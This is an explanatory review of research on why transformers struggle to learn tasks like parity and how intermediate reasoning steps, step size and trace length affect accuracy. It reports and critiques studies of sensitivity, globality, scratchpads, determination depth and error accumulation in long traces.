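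Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers on strings of 8 to 256 bits. As the strings grew, the transformers failed at parity and could not fit even their training data, which points to an obstacle in training. Yet the same kind of network learned majority, and some small transformers trained on strings of up to 32 bits also solved it at 256 bits. Five pretrained language models failed at majority with their reasoning switched off. The pretrained models' trouble with counting in one pass therefore probably comes at least partly from how they were trained.

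### Sensitivity

Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute models' failure to learn parity to the function's sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. In a string of 101 bits, flipping any bit changes the parity, so the sensitivity is 101. For majority, the average sensitivity over random strings of that length is about 8, because a single flip matters only when the numbers of zeros and ones are nearly tied.

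They prove that when average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, any weights that compute the function sit in a sharp minimum, where the error is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly. Training by small changes rarely ends up in such a minimum. Amiri and colleagues report that the middle digits of a product are also highly sensitive, and that a transformer they trained on 12-digit multiplication was least accurate on those digits. Writing the parity after each bit makes the minimum much less sharp, because each new parity depends only on one bit and the previous parity.

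The account applies to nine of the 19 tasks that Altabaa and colleagues tested, and it matched the training results for six. It correctly predicted failure on parity, the only failure it predicted. The network also failed to learn the other three tasks, which the account did not rule out: binary addition and two tasks that combine bits from positions named in the input. Low sensitivity is therefore not enough to make a step learnable.

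### How many tokens it takes to get a clue

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a different measure, the globality degree. It is roughly the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must see together before it can predict anything about the answer. The learner also knows the histogram, a count of how often each token occurs in the input. Formally, it is the smallest *k* for which some set *S* of *k* positions satisfies

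*I*(*X*[*S*], *P*; *Y*) ≥ 1/*n*^*c*

for some constant *c*. Here *X*[*S*] stands for the tokens at those positions, *P* for the histogram, *Y* for the answer and *n* for the length of the input. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much the tokens and the histogram together reduce uncertainty about the answer.

The parity of three particular bits in a long string has a globality of three, because knowing any two of them still leaves the answer equally likely to be odd or even. For the parity of half the bits, globality grows with the length of the string. But for the parity of all the bits, it is as low as possible, because the histogram includes the number of ones.

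Abbe and colleagues also designed a task in which the histogram does not help. The input lists the links of a graph, which is either one cycle of 2*n* points or two cycles of *n* points, and the model must decide whether two given points are connected. Any *n* − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least *n*. A transformer with 10 million parameters could not learn the task within 100,000 updates, each on 512 new examples, when *n* was 7 or more. A transformer passed 80 per cent accuracy on random graphs with 24 points and 24 links after about 2,000 updates, but it apparently relied on shortcuts such as how many links a point had.

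### Globality in a written trace

The same measure applies to a trace if we treat each token as an answer to predict from everything before it. For the string 1011, the running parities are odd, odd, even and odd. Each can be worked out from only two earlier tokens, so the trace has a globality of two at any length. In the cycle task, a trace that follows the links one at a time has a globality of three. Transformers learned both tasks easily when the training data contained such traces.

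A model with room to write intermediate steps may still fail to learn which steps to write. Abbe and colleagues call a scratchpad "agnostic" when training grades only the final answer and leaves the model to work out what to write. They prove that, for transformers that start from random weights, an agnostic scratchpad does not help with a version of the cycle task. This is probably because a partly correct path gives no information about the answer, so the grade doesn't indicate which of the written tokens were useful. A pretrained language model, by contrast, has already been trained on many worked solutions, so its early attempts may contain useful steps.

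A model can learn the wrong pattern even from correct traces. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on cycle problems whose traces took 6 steps, then tested it on problems that had the same number of points and links but took 12 steps. The model was perfect on the training problems and failed on the 12-step problems, because it had also learned how long a trace should be.

Their remedy, the inductive scratchpad, divides the trace into states. When the model writes a new state, it can attend only to the question and the latest state, and position numbers restart as if that state were the only one. For a cycle that runs from a to x to q and back to a, the trace is "a#x#q#a", where # separates the states. As in the single-copy program traces, the model has to learn one update that it can repeat. The model solved the 12-step problems with this format.

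It also helped with longer inputs:

| Task | Longest training input | Longest input solved | Change to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 30 bits | 50 or 55 bits, depending on the run | Random spaces between bits |
| Addition | 10 digits | 18 digits | Random spaces between digits |
| Addition | 4 digits | 26 digits | Random extra tokens |

These gains required special input formats, and the models still failed eventually. Each update also requires finding the next bit or digit in the question, which may be what limits the models.

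The evidence behind the various claims differs a good deal:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The cycle task has a globality of at least *n* | Proof |
| Transformers cannot efficiently learn a version with one or three cycles | Proof, for an idealised form of training |
| An agnostic scratchpad does not change this | Proof, for the same version |
| In general, transformers can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if globality stays constant as inputs grow, and always can if it does | Conjecture, with some experiments |
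| Inductive scratchpads extend to longer inputs | Experiments |

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why longer inputs are hard. With standard positional encodings and a fixed set of symbols, a model that has to learn a trace that also works on longer inputs can solve only problems in TC⁰, the same limit as for a single pass. The proofs that a trace can simulate any Turing machine therefore do not apply to what such a model can learn. The limit disappears if longer inputs may use more symbols. The paper's construction adds signpost tokens to handle repeated copying and records changes in values so that each lookup has only one match.

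### Parity with and without supervised steps

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied the parity of an unknown subset of a string's bits. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 bits out of 64. On random strings, the parities of any two different subsets agree only half the time, so a model that has found nearly the right subset does no better than guessing. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct, and tiny errors in computing it can hide the difference. Kim and Suzuki prove that when such errors are worst-case, gradient-based training without intermediate values needs a very large number of updates.

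The training examples contain enough information to identify the subset. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can find it from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bits. Gradient descent fails to find the subset because it averages over the examples instead of combining them.

Training on intermediate values makes the relevant bits easier to find. Kim and Suzuki pair up the 32 relevant bits, take the parity of each pair, then pair up the results and repeat, giving 31 parities including the answer. If bits are written as 1 and −1, a parity multiplied by its own two inputs always gives 1, while its product with any other two values averages close to zero. The gradient therefore clearly identifies the right two inputs. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn the whole task in a single update if training supplies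 the correct earlier values at each step, a method called teacher forcing. Their model already contains a function that turns two bits into a parity, so it only has to learn which two inputs to combine at each step.

They also trained such models on 100,000 strings of 64 bits:

| What training grades | Earlier values the model sees | Result for 32 relevant bits |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Its own | No better than guessing |
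| Every parity | Its own | Intermediate errors fell, but the answer stayed at guessing |
| Every parity | The correct ones | Solved |
| Every parity | Its own, with a filter | Solved in stages |

The filter blanks out later values until the earlier ones carry information, which keeps early mistakes from spreading through the rest of the chain. The setup in the first row is close to an agnostic scratchpad, because the model generated intermediate values but got no feedback on them. The model's failure in that setup is consistent with the theorem of Abbe and colleagues.

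Lintilhac and Shaikh instead consider the parity of all the bits and ask how well a trained model would do on new strings. For a string of *T* bits, their upper bounds on the error have the form

4*e*^(−*a* + *bT*) for a direct answer

4*T* × *e*^(−*a* + *b*) with running parities

where *a* grows with the number of training examples, and *b* reflects the sharpness and the size of the weights needed for a two-bit parity. They describe this as exponential growth without a trace and linear growth with one. In their formula, however, *b* also contains terms that depend on *T*, so the second bound grows faster than linearly.

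A higher upper bound does not prove that direct answers do worse. The bounds also assume an idealised learner that fits the training data perfectly, with weights no larger and no more sharply tuned than those in the hand-built network. Lintilhac and Shaikh found that trained models easily met this condition on functions made up of parities of one to five bits. Five bits was the largest size at which they could get training to succeed, and training took many times longer than it did for smaller parities.

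### Links that the data contain

In parity, every training example shows all the relevant bits and the answer, but ordinary text often leaves out the connection a question is about. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but the page on France may not mention it. A model trained on these pages can answer more easily if it writes "Paris" first.

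With probabilities, going through an intermediate variable *B* means computing

*P*(*C* | *A*) = Σ *P*(*C* | *B*) × *P*(*B* | *A*)

where the sum runs over the possible values of *B*. Suppose that when *A* is true, *B* is true 90 per cent of the time, and that *C* is true 80 per cent of the time when *B* is true and 20 per cent when it is false. The chance of *C* given *A* is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent. A model can work this out from examples that never show *A* and *C* together. Prystawski and colleagues prove for a simple chain of variables that, if training shows only neighbours together, going through the variables in between gives a less biased estimate than answering directly.

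"Why think step by step? Reasoning emerges from the locality of experience" tests this on random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. Each training example showed only part of a network, and certain pairs of variables never appeared together. When the examples showed neighbouring variables, the model estimated how the variables in those pairs were related much better if it first wrote out values for other variables. It usually chose useful variables to write out, and irrelevant ones did not help. When the examples grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the model did not learn reliable relationships that it could use as intermediate steps.

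Writing out intermediate steps made little difference when each example showed almost the whole network. Direct estimates were nearly perfect for pairs that had appeared together in training. A model could also learn the difficult pairs directly if the full examples included them, but this took over three times as much training as learning local links and chaining them. On this account, a model can infer one variable from another in a single step if the two often appear together in its training data, and needs intermediate steps if they don't. The experiments used simple artificial variables, so they show that gaps in training data can make reasoning useful, but not how often this happens with real text.

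### Which step sizes training can teach

Sensitivity and globality give different predictions for some kinds of parity:

| Parity of | Sensitivity account | Globality account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All *n* bits | Hard | Learnable | Failed |
| Half the bits | Hard | Hard | Failed for 32 of 64 |
| About log *n* bits | Not ruled out | Hard | Not tested here |
| A few fixed bits | Not ruled out | Learnable | Learned |
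| One more bit, given the last parity | Not ruled out | Learnable | Learned |

The result in the first row is evidence against globality as a complete account. It does not refute the conjecture, because the conjecture is about transformers whose positions can attend in both directions, and Altabaa and colleagues used transformers whose positions attend only to earlier ones. The locality account also doesn't explain the first two rows, because the examples showed all the bits together with the answer. It explains a different kind of failure, where the connection is simple but missing from the data.

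The sensitivity and globality accounts both imply that parity is easier to learn in steps that combine only a few bits. Amiri and colleagues' running parities could advance about three bits at a time, so each written parity depended on four earlier tokens. This is close to the five-bit limit that Lintilhac and Shaikh found, although the two studies used different models and tasks. Neither number is a general limit, since a larger model or more training might allow a few more bits.

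Globality could also explain why models that added four numbers learned the units digit late, because the four numbers' units digits help predict it only when taken together. A step that takes little computation can therefore still be hard to learn.

Globality is a property of the training data, not the network, so adding easier examples can make a larger step learnable. The cycle task deliberately excludes every easy case, but Saparov and colleagues included many when they trained transformers to search graphs within one pass. Those transformers had difficulty with larger graphs, which suggests that adding easier cases helps only up to a point.

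## Is there a best size for a reasoning step?

A model can often learn several ways of dividing the same task into steps. As with the line and instruction traces of Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, finer steps are easier, but there are more of them, and each is another chance to make a mistake. If easier steps raise accuracy and longer traces lower it, an intermediate step size should work best.

### A trace as a series of choices

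*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats a trace as a path through a tree. At each step the model picks one of *m* options, and each complete path leads to a different answer. The paper estimates how often a trained network picks the wrong option and how this depends on *m*.

The estimate is geometric. Each input is a point in a space with *d* dimensions, where *d*, the intrinsic dimension, is roughly the number of independent ways in which inputs differ. The network has learned from *D* examples, divided equally among the options. It is right on those examples and less certain the further a new input lies from the nearest example with the same answer. Adding options raises the error in two ways:

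- Each option has fewer examples, so the nearest one is further away. The distance grows in proportion to (*m*/*D*)^(1/*d*).
- The regions that belong to different options lie closer together, so the network's probabilities have to change faster from one point to the next. The required rate grows at least in proportion to *m*^(1/*d*).

Multiplying the distance by the rate gives an upper bound on the error of one step, proportional to *m*^(2/*d*) / *D*^(1/*d*).

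The chance of at least one wrong choice in a trace is no greater than the sum of the chances at each step. If a task has *N* possible answers and every step offers *m* options, the trace has ln *N* / ln *m* steps, and the bound for the whole trace is proportional to

(ln *N* / ln *m*) × *m*^(2/*d*)

This is smallest when ln *m* = *d*/2. The best number of options per step is therefore e^(*d*/2), and the best number of steps is (2/*d*) ln *N*. The table works this out for a task with 1,024 possible answers:

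| Steps | Options per step | Relative bound if *d* = 3 | Relative bound if *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 102 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 32 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 15.9 | 11.5 |

The figures are comparable only within a column, because the omitted factors also depend on *d*. With three dimensions, the best number of options is about 4.5, so five steps of four options are almost ideal. With ten dimensions, the best number is about 148, and splitting the task does not help.

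The bound is also lowest when all steps offer the same number of options. With *d* = 3, two steps of 32 options give a bound of 20, but one step of 4 and one of 256 give about 43. Nearly all of that comes from the larger step. Small transformers that Nadgir and colleagues trained on artificial logic problems made the fewest errors when the tree branched equally at every level.

### How far the derivation can be trusted

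The comparison with direct answers is between two upper bounds on error, and a lower upper bound does not prove a lower error. The derivation assumes that the network's probabilities change no faster than they must, that every option has equally many examples, and that *d* and *D* stay the same whatever the size of the step. The theory also assumes that each step has only one correct continuation and that the model has already identified the plausible continuations, so it covers errors in choosing among them but not failures to generate the right one.

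The best size is very sensitive to *d*. Nadgir and colleagues sorted the same photographs into different numbers of classes and estimated an intrinsic dimension of 6.45 from the growth in errors. They call this close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5, but the best size is about 25 options if *d* is 6.45 and about 1,800 if *d* is 15.

Each option must also correspond to one connected region of inputs. When the researchers grouped the photographs at random instead of by meaning, the error stayed roughly constant as the number of classes grew. Parity severely violates this assumption, because flipping any bit changes the answer. It has only two possible answers, so counting them would wrongly suggest that a model can easily learn to answer directly. The number of options therefore measures how many outcomes a step can have, not how much computation it takes to find the right one.

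Some measurements on real models fit the theory. In Qwen3-32B, the intrinsic dimension stayed fairly constant along worked solutions to GSM8K problems and was similar for direct answers. The model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, was about ten times lower in the worked solutions than in either direct answers or ordinary text. But many tokens in a worked solution are predictable wording or repeated numbers, so low uncertainty per token does not establish how many options a whole step has.

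Nadgir and colleagues also varied reasoning length with five prompts, which ranged from asking for only the important steps to asking the model to check each step twice. Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths on GSM8K and on 500 problems from MATH. They sorted DeepSeek-V3's results on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, into four groups of problems by length of reasoning, and chose the group boundaries that gave the clearest pattern. Even so, the group with the longest reasoning showed no clear best length.

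They acknowledge that these experiments do not definitively prove that a best length exists. The experiments provide even less evidence about step size, because most of the prompts lengthened the trace with explanations and checks. An example solution for the longest setting calculates that half of 48 is 24 and then checks the result twice, which doesn't make the original calculation any smaller.

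### Adding numbers in larger or smaller steps

An experiment that does vary step size comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*. They trained small GPT-2 models with five to nine layers on long additions in which only the last digit counts. Brackets fix the order, and a control token tells the model how many additions to do in each step. For 5 + (4 + ((2 + 1) + 3)), the model can do one addition at a time:

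2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 4 + 6 = 0, 5 + 0 = 5

or two at a time:

(2 + 1) + 3 = 6, 5 + (4 + 6) = 5

Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps increased, and the peak moved towards more steps for longer problems and fewer steps for models with more layers. These are the results they report for one model on problems with 24 additions. The last column is the step accuracy that would produce each result if errors were independent:

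| Additions per step | Steps | Correct answers | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 68% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 12 | 89% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 94% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 6 | 95% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 96% | 99.2% |

The smallest steps were not the most accurate, probably because in each step the model must first write out what to add next, then add it. Going from one addition per step to 12 changed the training loss on the sums by a factor of about 10,000. The loss on writing out the sub-question changed by a factor of only about three, and it was higher for single additions. Splitting a sum that the model can already do reliably makes the addition easier, but the model must find its place in the expression more often. Rahmani saw the same kind of failure when Code World Model updated variables correctly but wrote the wrong next line.

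Wu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula. For *T* additions in *N* steps, accuracy is proportional to

[(1 − *T*/*C*) × (1 − *T*/(*NM*))]^*N*

The first bracket is the chance that the model writes the right sub-question, which falls as *T* approaches *C*, the longest problem its training covers. The second is the chance that it answers the sub-question correctly, where *M* is the number of additions it can manage in one step. In this formula, the best number of steps rises with *T* and falls with *M*. The best size of each step also rises with *T*, because sub-questions are harder to write in a longer problem, so it is better to write fewer of them.

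The formula fits the table poorly. Halving a step halves its calculation error but doubles the number of steps, so splitting hardly changes the total error. If the constant of proportionality is 1, accuracy can never exceed e^(−*T*/*M*), and getting 96 per cent of these problems right would require an *M* of almost 600, although the models trained on steps of at most 12 additions. Splitting helps substantially only if the error falls faster than the size of the step. The researchers present the formula as a simple case. For a wider range of error functions, they prove the weaker result that very long traces always fail and that any best length above one step has a lower bound, which rises with difficulty and falls with capability.

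Evidence for the prediction that harder problems need larger steps is mixed. The 2025 experiments showed this trend, but a published summary of the 2026 conference version of *When More Is Less* reports that a six-layer model did best with steps of 4, 5, 4 and 4 additions on problems with 16, 24, 32 and 40 additions, respectively.

### Trace length in language models

Wu and colleagues used language models to generate 60 solutions to each of a set of difficult MATH problems, and varied the number of steps by providing worked examples of different complexity. Qwen2.5 did best with 14 steps at 1.5 billion parameters and with 4 steps at 72 billion. Accuracy at the best number of steps was as much as 40 percentage points higher than in the longest solutions. The best number of steps also tended to be higher for questions that a model got wrong more often, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.57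 across five Qwen and Llama models.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The researchers counted every line as a step, grouped the lengths in bins of five for the comparison between models, and used only 30 questions per model. They also defined the best length as the one that scored highest in the sample, which exaggerates its lead over other lengths.

Another problem is that models tend to write more when they are stuck. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that incorrect responses were significantly longer than correct ones. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the shortest of several traces for the same mathematics question was more accurate than a random one by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average, and the longest was less accurate by 5.4 to 18.8 points. Comparing traces for the same question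 rules out differences in question difficulty, but a trace may still be long because an early mistake led the model into extra work, in which case cutting the trace short would not make it correct.

There is also evidence that a trace can be too short. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that a model succeeds on a question only if its trace exceeds a threshold number of tokens for that question. Shorter traces may fail because their steps are too large, but the finding is about total length and does not identify which step fails.

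Nadgir and colleagues' theory also predicts shorter traces for stronger models. They suggest that a larger model represents more of the dimensions that matter, which raises *d* in their formula and lowers the best number of steps. But their account of difficulty differs from Wu and colleagues' because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Going from a thousand possible answers to a million doubles the number of steps.

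### What reinforcement learning did to length

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's good attempts, making them more likely in future. Wu and colleagues applied it to a GPT-2 model that had learned to solve problems with 24 additions in 5, 6, 8, 12 or 24 steps. They rewarded only correct answers, and within 40 training steps the model favoured five-step solutions, which were the most accurate at 96 per cent.

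They explain this by treating each length as a separate option with a fixed chance of success. Training then shifts probability towards lengths that succeed more often than average, until only the best one remains. But five steps was also the shortest length available, so the experiment can't show whether training favours the best length or the shortest. The explanation also assumes that the model's accuracy on each step stays fixed, whereas real training changes it.

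In a more realistic test on LeetCode programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B's responses became shorter on average while its accuracy rose. The 2025 paper calls this a bias towards simplicity. In the abstract of the version published a year later, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning more neutrally, as a way to calibrate trace length. That description fits the theory better, because a model whose traces start out too short should learn to write longer ones.

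The length of the training solutions matters too. A six-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length for its size did better than a nine-layer model trained on mixed lengths, and its lead was larger on longer problems. With pretrained models, Wu and colleagues grouped finished answers by trace length, kept the three groups whose members agreed most, and took a majority vote among those. This beat an ordinary majority vote on 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

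### Choices that depend on earlier choices

Both theories treat the number of steps as something to optimise. Hellerstein (2026), in *On the Complexity of Determinations*, argues that some tasks require a minimum number of steps, because one choice must be final before the next can be made. His main example is filling a row of *k* positions with values from a list of *m*. The rules allow only *s* of those values to follow any given value, and any sequence that obeys them is acceptable.

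Filling one position at a time always works and takes *k* rounds. If two neighbouring positions are filled in the same round, the second choice doesn't take the first into account, and under random rules it fits with probability *s*/*m*. Someone who uses only *r* rounds and tries *w* sequences in parallel therefore succeeds with probability at most

*w* × (*s*/*m*)^(*k* − *r*)

If a sequence has ten positions, each position can take 100 values, and each value has five permitted successors, then using five rounds instead of ten gives each sequence at most a one in 3.2 million chance of being valid.

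Hellerstein calls the minimum number of rounds the determination depth. The argument concerns tasks with several acceptable results, such as writing a plan. A task with exactly one right answer has a depth of zero, however hard the answer is to compute, so the argument sets no minimum number of rounds for multiplication or parity.

The lower bound may not apply to a language model, because the proof assumes that whoever fills a position has not looked up which values may follow the previous one. If all the rules are in the prompt, a sufficiently capable network could work out a complete valid sequence before writing any of it. Hellerstein notes that a strategy with full knowledge of a particular set of rules needs only one round.

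He also proves what he calls a conservation law. One larger step can combine several dependent choices, but the computation inside it must then be deep enough to make them in order. Ten dependent choices could take ten simple steps, or two steps that each make five choices in sequence. In a transformer, dependent choices use up some of the serial depth of a forward pass, but one pass can fit more than one of them. The argument therefore constrains written steps and internal depth together, rather than fixing the number of written steps.

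The minimum is firmer when information arrives only after a choice. An agent can't choose its next search based on results it hasn't received. Hellerstein proves that, under certain conditions, when new information can keep arriving, more computation between choices can't reduce the number of rounds. Random sampling has a similar effect, because the software picks a token only after the forward pass has finished. A model that wrote two tokens in one round could mix "New York" and "Los Angeles" into "New Angeles". Ordinary language models avoid this problem by writing one token at a time. Hellerstein applies his bound to diffusion models, which write many tokens per round.

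### Does backtracking change the best size?

Hellerstein assumes that choices are irrevocable, and he lists text generation with backtracking among the open problems. Backtracking would let a model fill several positions at once and repair the ones that don't fit. But the choices would still depend on each other. Repairing one position can break its link to the next, which then needs its own repair, so the model may still end up going through the sequence one position at a time.

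Correcting errors has a clearer effect on the trade-off between easy steps and long traces, because both theories assume that one error ruins a trace. If the model in the addition experiment caught and repaired half of its errors, whatever the step size, its accuracy would rise from 68 to about 82 per cent with single additions and from 96 to 98 per cent with five additions per step. Small steps would lose less accuracy, but the larger steps would still be best.

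Training on corrected mistakes had a stronger effect in the 2026 version of *When More Is Less*, according to the same summary. The researchers inserted errors followed by corrections into the training solutions with a probability of 30 per cent:

| Additions in the problem | Best number of steps, ordinary training | Best number of steps, with corrections | Best additions per step, with corrections |
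|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 24 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 32 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 40 | 10 | 5 | 8 |

If corrections had fixed the same share of errors at every step size, the best size would hardly have changed. They must have helped larger steps more, perhaps because a second attempt at a difficult sum often succeeds. In this experiment, correcting mistakes made larger steps worthwhile, even though they are harder to get right the first time.

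Reasoning models don't necessarily benefit from more backtracking. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues examined ten reasoning models and found that shorter traces with less reviewing were generally more accurate, according to a summary by arxiviq. They also introduced a measure of the share of a trace's steps that belong to abandoned lines of reasoning. Models probably backtrack more on difficult questions, so the lower accuracy of traces with more backtracking doesn't show that backtracking caused the errors.

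## Why do long traces of easy steps still fail?

The simplest model of how rare mistakes add up over a long trace gives every step the same chance of success. In experiments, accuracy often falls more suddenly than this model predicts, because the steps affect each other.

### From step accuracy to length

If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a trace of *H* steps that are each correct with probability *p* succeeds with probability *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the longest trace that meets the target:

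*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Halving a small error rate roughly doubles *H*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that slow progress on short questions can therefore hide fast progress on long tasks. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 per cent looks minor on a test of single steps, but it roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete.

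### A running total

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to reply with the running total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct replies to those words, in that order, are 88, 57 and −7. The prompt supplies both the plan and the facts, so the model only has to look up a number and add it.

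The models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 versions with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered directly. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half of the sequences entirely right after 15 turns. If step accuracy were constant, it would have to be about 95.5 per cent or lower to produce that result.

The first turn is easier than the others, however, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number in the dictionary. By turn 100, the total is typically several hundred. Near-perfect first answers therefore don't show that the models could reliably do the full step of looking up a number and adding it, but accuracy also kept falling over the later turns.

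The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added two given numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they added each given number to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the number up. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of maintaining a state while retrieving information. Serial depth may contribute, because a model that answers directly has to find the number before it can start adding it.

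### Learning from one's own mistakes

Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it accumulates the model's own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each update against the previous total, whether or not that total was correct, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later updates count as wrong.

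Even with a fully correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. The longer text and larger totals may explain some of that loss. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Neither the length of the text nor the size of the totals readily explains this further drop. Language models learn to produce likely continuations of text, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

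Increasing model size solved only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell when it contained errors.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier totals. A model that does not use its last total has to add up all the previous words again, which takes more work but keeps old mistakes out of the sum.

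Removing old turns from the conversation also helped models without reasoning. This works because the latest total contains everything the next step needs, as in the single-copy traces of computer programs. Asking models to check their previous answer worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 at first but used up its context window sooner, and Qwen3 sometimes made mistakes while checking.

Self-conditioning may also happen in less artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of AI agents and judged that 20 to 48 per cent, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. But they counted cases where an agent kept repeating an unsuccessful plan, which could also mean that it had no better plan.

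### How many additions in one reply?

In a second experiment, each model received many words at once and gave only the final total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list each model could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy.

Without written reasoning, large models managed only a few additions. The paper is inconsistent about the limit. Its introduction says that models such as DeepSeek-V3 fail at four steps, while its results section says that no model managed more than six. In an appendix, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models fail with just two words per turn. In some of these failures, Qwen3 tried to split the step by writing a calculation such as "39 + 51 = 90" in the answer space, which the rules did not allow.

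With reasoning, the same task separated the leading models of 2025 widely. The last column gives the step accuracy that the horizon formula implies:

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

These lengths are approximate, since Sinha and colleagues ran only 20 to 50 trials per leading model. At 80 per cent accuracy, 50 trials leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The lengths also describe one generation of models rather than a lasting limit.

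The list does not have to be a chain of 2,176 dependent steps. Addition works in any order, so a model can sum parts of the list separately and combine them. With only 100 words in the dictionary, each would appear about 22 times in GPT-5's longest list, and a model could count the repeats and multiply. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed-depth network could in theory learn to add the whole list in one pass. (The turn-by-turn version avoids this problem, because each word arrives only after the previous answer.)

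They therefore replaced the numbers with two-by-two matrices and asked the models for the product. Theorists generally believe that TC⁰ circuits, which have fixed depth, can't multiply arbitrarily long chains of matrices. Without reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two. That failure has little to do with chain length, because multiplying two of these matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions. Reasoning again helped substantially.

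### When small errors add up

*A model of errors in transformers*, by Raju and Netrapalli, gives a different reason why a constant error rate fits badly. In a repetitive task, each step needs only a few earlier tokens, but attention also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. Over a long text, these small contributions can add up. Once the resulting error in the final vector passes a threshold, the model picks the wrong token.

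The weights stay the same throughout, so a flaw that distorts one step tends to distort later ones as well. Raju and Netrapalli therefore don't multiply separate chances of success. They consider the largest error anywhere in the output and ask whether it stays below the threshold. They treat this error as a vector with *q* independent components, each drawn from a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the length of the task, *c*. This gives

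accuracy = probability that (*z*₁² + … + *z*_q²) / *q* < 1 / (*rc*²)

where each *z* is a random number from the standard bell curve. The parameter *r* measures how much noise builds up per token, and *q* is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. The original uses an incomplete gamma function, which also allows values of *q* that are not whole numbers. For *q* = 2, the formula reduces to

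accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

Here is how that compares with a constant error rate if both give 50 per cent at 69 steps:

| Steps | Constant 1% error rate | Two-parameter formula, *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 99.97% |
| 35 | 70% | 93% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 138 | 25% | 16% |
| 690 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The formula gives almost perfect accuracy on short tasks, then a steep fall, then a long tail in which accuracy shrinks in proportion to *c*^(−*q*). (The paper's main text doubles this exponent, but its own derivation gives −*q*.)

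Raju and Netrapalli tested it on about 200,000 prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of simple formulas, choosing the best non-adjacent numbers from a list, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, multiplication, and three kinds of addition. The curve fitted well in nearly every case.

It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the number of digits. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. When they told it to add digit by digit, the results followed the curve.

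The good fits are better evidence for the shape of the decline than for its cause. If the noise at different positions were unrelated, the width of the bell curve would grow with the square root of *c* instead of *c*, and a model with that assumption fitted equally well on average. It is also doubtful that *q* is a number of directions. Its fitted values range from 0.24 to 13.9, and even the repaired addition test gave a fraction, 0.56, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

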